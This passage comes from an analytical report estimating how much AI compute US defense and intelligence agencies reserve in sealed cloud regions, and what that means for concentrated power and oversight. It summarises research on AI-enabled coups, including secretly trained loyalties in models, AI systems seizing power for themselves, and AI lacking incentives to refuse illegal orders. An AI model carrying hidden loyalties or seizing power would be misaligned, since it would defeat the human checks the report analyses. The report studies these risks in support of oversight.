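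The value of r depends on which explanation is correct. The sealed capacity could be several times what the GPU count implies if Amazon fills its classified regions with Trainium chips, but only slightly more than the count implies if GovCloud gets most of the power.

### How the plans compare with existing capacity

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with the earlier figure of more than 15 million. Of those, 12 million were running if chips take six months to go from sale to operation, or 16 million if they take three.

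Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If operating capacity grew that much during 2026, it would reach 31 to 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

Power data give a similar total. The 99 data centers that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's operating AI capacity, which implies about 34 gigawatts in all, or 31 to 40 million H100-equivalents at the rates above. The agreement is partly luck, because coverage could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent.

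The largest site by power is Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it slightly ahead of Colossus 2, though Colossus 2 has more computing capacity.

| | Status | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, end of 2026 | Operating; extrapolated | About 34 GW | 31 to 42 million |
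| OpenAI, end of 2025 | Operating | 1.9 GW | 1.74 million |
| New Carlisle | Operating | 1.04 GW | About 0.8 million in June |
| Colossus 2 | Operating | 0.95 GW | About 1.1 million |
| Amazon's government plan | Announced | 1.1 to 1.3 GW | 1.0 to 1.5 million |
| AI Arsenal | Requested | 0.5 to 0.8 GW | 0.5 to 0.9 million |
| 100,000 government GPUs | Announced; perhaps part of Amazon's plan | At least 0.14 GW | 0.23 to 0.25 million if Blackwell |

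Amazon's planned government capacity, once built, would therefore be about as large as the biggest AI data center operating today. It would have up to two-thirds the power capacity of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, but OpenAI has kept growing. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that OpenAI will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, four or five times what Amazon plans for government.

These comparisons measure future projects against present capacity, so they overstate the share the projects will have on completion. If Amazon could switch on 1.4 million H100-equivalents today, they would make up about 4 percent of the world's total, but only 1.5 percent if the total first grew another 2.6-fold. Chips bought later will do more per watt, which would offset part of the decline in share.

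### An upper limit from spending

Contract values give a rough limit on how many reserved chips agencies could already be paying for. Epoch AI estimates that a large AI data center costs its owner $8.5 million a year per megawatt of IT power, including electricity, staff and gradual hardware replacement. A company with a sealed cluster has to recover roughly that much from the government alone.

A deliberately high estimate of annual cloud spending includes three contracts:

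- JWCC's $3.9 billion in orders, spread over five years, comes to about $0.8 billion a year.
- The intelligence agencies' C2E contract averages $2 billion a year if it is worth $30 billion over its 15 years.
- The NSA's contract with Amazon averages $1 billion a year if it reaches its reported maximum of $10 billion and lasts 10 years.

The total is $3.8 billion a year. If all of it went to AI computing and the suppliers made no profit, it would support about 0.45 gigawatts, or 400,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents. Companies own roughly 30 million of the H100-equivalents now operating, so r would be at most about 1.7 percent.

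The real figure is probably much lower, because agencies also use these contracts for storage, databases and ordinary servers. If a tenth of the money went to AI chips, the agencies would have about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or two of the hypothetical clusters, and r would be less than 0.2 percent.

The limit could still be too low. Some agencies may have other secret contracts, and Amazon may have installed chips in its classified regions before any agency started paying for them. The annual cost also depends on how long the hardware lasts. Epoch AI estimates this cost at about $7 billion per gigawatt if servers last seven years and $13 billion if they last three, so a seven-year life would raise the limit to about 2 percent.

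Reaching the 5 percent in the earlier illustration would be much harder. It would take about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly the capacity of Amazon's entire government expansion if it were already running. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, suppliers would have to recover $11 to $14 billion a year, about a tenth of the combined budget request for the two US intelligence programs.

### The range

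The highest estimate for Maven's text processing, doubled to allow for a complete backup, is 3,200 H100s. Other agencies and uses need chips too, so roughly 3,000 is a cautious minimum for the total, though it could be lower if Maven's models are efficient and other demand is low.

US defense and intelligence agencies have therefore reserved an estimated 3,000 to 500,000 operating H100-equivalents, or about 0.01 to 1.7 percent of company-owned capacity. With the 2025 shares, counting those chips would raise the state-directed share from 15 percent to at most 16.4 percent. With P and C corrected for uneven coverage, the state-directed share would be 3.4 to 5 percent. Uncertainty about what public bodies own affects the total more than uncertainty about what these agencies have reserved.

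Other countries' reservations would add to this, and China's are the largest unknown. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in China since 2022. If the Chinese state had exclusive use of half of that through private companies, the state-directed share would rise by 5 percentage points, more than three times the highest US estimate.

The US estimate would improve most if Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle published a combined count, by chip type, of the AI chips now running in their Secret and Top Secret regions. This count would replace all the assumptions about spending and prices, and the companies could publish it without naming a site or an agency. If only one company disclosed its count, Amazon's would probably help most, because Amazon has received more than half of the recorded JWCC money and has the oldest classified regions.

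## What reserved capacity says about concentrated power

Reserved capacity is probably less than 2 percent of the AI computing power that companies own, but some critics argue that its growth would be a warning sign. AI could let a president or a few officials do things that once needed the cooperation of thousands of people, and a sealed data center would help them do them in secret. Other critics worry more about the companies, because the military depends on so few of them.

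### Staff as a check on leaders

People who try to seize power illegally have always needed help, according to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Soldiers and officials have to carry out their orders, and a coup can fail because too many refuse. AI that could do the same work would remove the need to persuade them. The researchers describe three dangers:

- Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them instead of to the law.
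- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that other people trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Reserved capacity could help leaders replace staff with AI or keep a powerful model to themselves. It has less to do with secret loyalties, which a developer could train into a model on its own chips.

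*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) argues that federal employees have several reasons to resist an illegal order. The law protects them if they refuse, and a later administration could prosecute them if they obey. They also leak, which is how the public learned of the abuses at Abu Ghraib prison. AI systems have none of these incentives unless someone designs in a substitute. The paper adds that control of data centers is easier to centralize than control of a large workforce.

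Secrecy makes abuse harder to find. The law professor Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain, used inside programs that few people are allowed to see. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her book, she writes that secrecy also reduces the number of people who work on a policy, which can make the policy worse and help officials hide their mistakes.

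The final argument is that suppliers could become too dependent on the executive branch to refuse its demands. The main evidence is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the department could have ended the contract or reopened it to competition, and calling the company a supply-chain risk may have a chilling effect on others.

Government purchases give much less leverage over the largest suppliers than over smaller ones. Amazon's recorded JWCC obligations average about $150 million a year, or 0.14 percent of AWS's 2024 revenue. A smaller company such as CoreWeave could come to depend on a single large defense order.

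### Capacity and capability

Replacing staff might not take much computing. In the estimate for Maven that assumed 100 billion active parameters and 3 percent utilization, one H100 could process about 25 million tokens a day. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster of 23,000 H100-equivalents could process about 575 billion tokens a day, enough to run about 57,500 AI workers if each read and wrote an illustrative 10 million tokens a day.

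For comparison, the Defense Department cut more than 78,000 civilian employees in 2025, about 10 percent of its civilian workforce. MeriTalk's summary of a Government Accountability Office (GAO) review attributes the cuts to budget planning, resignations and a hiring freeze rather than AI.

If AI could do the work of an agency's staff, a few clusters might be enough, and they would be a tiny share of the world's chips. The share of computing capacity reserved for agencies is therefore a poor warning sign of concentrated power. It could stay below 1 percent while AI replaced a large part of an agency's staff, or rise to 5 percent because agencies were processing more satellite images.

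To have capable AI workers, an agency needs good models, usable data and people who know when to trust the results, as well as chips. The Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for initial demonstrations of its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry, even though eight suppliers already had approval for its most highly classified networks.

AI does not always obey either, as Claude's refusals showed. The Pentagon's request to OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" is more direct evidence about the loyalty of AI staff than a chip count would be, but it also has an innocent explanation: a missile unit needs a model that will discuss missiles.

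Leaders can also use AI to manage staff without reserving any chips. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning, according to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025). Meta had published the model's weights, so it could not stop this use.

Some readers of *AI-enabled coups* questioned whether a human coup deserves as much attention as AI systems seizing power for themselves. One reply under the paper argued that the two are connected, because plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use other people to control it. An official who replaced most of a sealed region's users with AI would face the same problem.

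### What an agency gains and loses by sealing its computing

Agencies have good reasons to seal their computing. A foreign spy who broke into an intelligence system could expose informants or learn which weapons do not work. Microsoft's use of engineers in China showed how a company's ordinary maintenance can create such a risk. An agency that wanted only to protect Secret data would still buy a sealed region.

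However, a sealed region removes one outside check, because the supplier may not see usage records like those that led Microsoft to cut off some services to an Israeli military unit.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone making that case has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways to correct it fail. In a classified region, correction depends largely on insiders such as cleared technicians and agency lawyers, and on inspectors and congressional committees with access to secret programs. Having fewer human users would reduce the number of potential witnesses.

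### The case that companies have too much power

*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) argues that the military has given up too much control to its suppliers. During the Second World War, government planners decided what industry would build and at what price. From the late 1970s, the government outsourced more of its technology and lost much of its ability to develop and maintain it. It now mostly rents AI, so it has limited power to oversee the models and data behind decisions about war.

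The Maven Smart System shows how the military can come to depend on one supplier. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The platform combines data from sensors, data brokers and the open web with tools for choosing targets. Replacing Palantir would therefore be much harder than replacing the language model inside its software.

Suppliers also try to influence the rules they sell under. Palantir's Shyam Sankar called for a "defense Reformation" to change how the government does business, and the weapons maker Anduril published a 7,000-word document calling for changes in Pentagon purchasing, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). Both companies would benefit from faster purchases with fewer conditions, though lobbying does not prove that they get what they want.

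Companies could also keep their best AI for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a few developers could build internal systems that rival the abilities of states, and that governments could come to rely on them for critical operations. One example of exclusive access is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* calls this a useful precedent but objects that a private company chose who could use the model to defend themselves.

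Reducing cloud companies' power over the military can concentrate more power in the government. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own capacity, especially the systems that organize military data. If it also bought its own chips through the AI Arsenal, the Pentagon would depend less on cloud companies, and those companies would have less power to refuse it. Government ownership would therefore make independent oversight more important.

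### Who would win a dispute

If the executive is stronger than the companies, a supplier that rejects its terms would probably give in or quickly lose the work. If the companies are stronger, the government would probably back down or spend years trying to stop using the supplier.

In two disputes over Pentagon AI, the company involved could refuse the work but could not stop it, because others took it over. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. Anthropic kept its two limits in 2026 and lost the Pentagon's business, and other developers' models replaced Claude in Maven within months.

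Toh and Mullins doubt that the military has found an adequate replacement for Claude. But some of their evidence dates from March, and the Pentagon says most of the classified work had moved to other models by September. If so, the military replaced a model developer far faster than the vendor-dependence argument suggests.

A dispute with the owner of Maven or a cloud region could go differently. During a JWCC order, Amazon has to keep working while the two sides argue, so the department should prevail in the short term. When the contract ends, Amazon can ask for better terms, and to leave, the department would have to move its data and get another system approved. Toh and Mullins say the military already has little flexibility to leave a single vendor in some cases. The Pentagon does not appear to have had a public dispute of this kind with Palantir or Amazon, so the prediction is untested.

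### Telling procurement from concentration

Some changes would be harder to explain as ordinary purchasing. The table lists five and whether outsiders could see them in December 2026.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Visible now? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity grows faster than total capacity | Agencies are adopting AI late | No; nobody publishes a count |
| One agency gets stronger models than anyone else | A dangerous model needs careful testing | Partly, if the developer announces it |
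| Auditors and testers lose staff or access | Cost cutting | Yes, for staff |
| Domestic agencies use defense chips to analyze Americans' data | Joint counterterrorism work | Mostly no |
| Military jobs displace civilian customers | A real emergency | Probably, because the customers would complain |

Agencies' share of the world's AI computing capacity rises only if their capacity grows faster than everyone else's. If agencies had 100,000 H100-equivalents one year and 260,000 the next, their share would not change if the rest of the world's capacity also grew 2.6-fold. If they had 400,000 instead, their share would rise by about half. The value of new JWCC orders per month was more than four times as high in the year after August 2024 as before, but none of that growth can be identified as AI computing.

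The Pentagon's policy is to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release, which suggests that it is trying to keep up with what the public can use. A deal that gave one agency a much stronger model and withheld it from the rest of government would be more worrying, and if the deal were secret, it could go undetected for years.

The evidence of weaker oversight is already substantial. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing responsible AI use had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department's independent weapons-testing office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing later recovered in part, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's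 push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum made the reliability and control of AI one of its four priorities, but Kane and Chaudhry note that it assigned no office or money to the work. All this could equally reflect a department in a hurry or one trying to avoid scrutiny. GAO, which works for Congress, was still able to investigate both offices and publish its findings.

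Any federal agency that meets the requirements can use an IL6 cloud, so a domestic agency's presence there is not suspicious. How the agency uses the cloud matters more. The Oxford comment argues that existing law has significant gaps on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and that purchasing rules cannot fill them. An agency could therefore obey both the law and its cloud contract while doing something that most people assume is illegal.

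There is no publicly known case of defense or intelligence agencies taking priority over other customers for commercial AI computing capacity. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee posted an amendment that would have the Pentagon plan how to work with AI developers and "compute cluster providers" in a crisis. Such a plan would be sensible, but Congress could also ask the Pentagon to state in it who would lose access and who would decide when the crisis was over.

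### Disclosure and oversight

Among the proposed reforms, counts of chips would help outside researchers, and investigations could show what agencies do with the chips.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public total of reserved capacity | Whether the share is rising | Low, after agencies agree on how to count | A sudden jump could reveal a new program |
| Separate totals from cloud companies | Which suppliers matter most | Low for the companies | A total could reveal the size of one or two sites |
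| Classified reports to Congress | Purposes, agencies and exceptions | Staff time in the agencies and Congress | Committees may ignore the reports |
| Access for inspectors general | Actual use and possible abuse | Experts with clearances | Spies would target the inspectors' records |

#### Public totals

The government could publish a yearly total of the chips its defense and intelligence agencies have reserved, perhaps after a one-year delay, just as it publishes a total for the intelligence budget. No bill appears to propose this. The Stop Secret Spending Act would require the government to publish the value of missing awards, but an award's value is a poor guide to the number of chips reserved.

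Congress could add the count to an existing report. The fiscal 2026 defense act changed the requirements for the Pentagon's high-performance computing roadmap and included a provision on data centers on military bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

Separate totals for each company would correct the ownership datasets more precisely but also reveal more. Amazon has only two Secret regions and two Top Secret ones, so anyone who knew the sites could use its total to guess roughly how many chips were at each. If the agencies classified the counts, securities law would bar the companies from including them in their filings. A single figure for all four JWCC suppliers would reduce both the commercial and the security risk.

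#### Reports to Congress

Deeks wants a framework law for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the law on covert action, according to Just Security's *The Double Black Box*. She also proposes a duty to notify Congress of certain AI decisions, like the War Powers Resolution's duty for military action, as a review in Lawfare explains. The committees would then learn what reserved capacity is for as well as how much there is.

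The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its review of an autonomous weapon, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, Institute for Law & AI, 2026). The notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver, but classified details can go in an annex. A notice about a large new block of reserved chips could use the same format.

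Another part of the act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. It would cover GenAI.mil but not a system that 20 intelligence officers ran on all 23,000 H100-equivalents of the hypothetical cluster. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. Congress could close this gap by also requiring assessments of any system that uses more than a set amount of computing.

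Requiring more reports will not help if nobody reads them. The number of reports that Congress requires from the Defense Department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon's technology chief has described using AI to draft an annual report from its source papers, a task that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. A short table of chips, users and purposes would be harder to pad than a prose report and easier to compare from year to year.

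The House's fiscal 2027 defense bill would create a program to report and track AI incidents in the Defense Department, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The program could reveal failures that a count of chips would not, though officials who deliberately misuse a system may not report it.

#### Inspectors and prior approval

Rozenshtein proposes an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts who can enter classified systems. This would be the most direct way to find misuse. An inspector could see from the records behind a cloud company's monthly bills that an office had suddenly started using 5,000 chips at night, then ask what the office was using them for.

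Inspectors need protection from being fired as well as access. In January 2025, President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether any watchdog can stay independent if the Supreme Court gives presidents more control over the executive branch. They also suggest exploring AI that would send updates directly to congressional committees. Such a system could report when reserved chips changed users, but it would also give spies another connection to attack.

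The strictest proposal, from LawAI, is for Congress to designate "Protected Use Cases" in which the president could not deploy certain AI without congressional approval. The president would have to describe the system and its safeguards. This would stop a harmful use before it began, whereas an inspector might find it months later. But it could also delay an urgent defense against a cyberattack. Congress would probably need enough votes to override a veto, since few presidents would willingly give up that much control.
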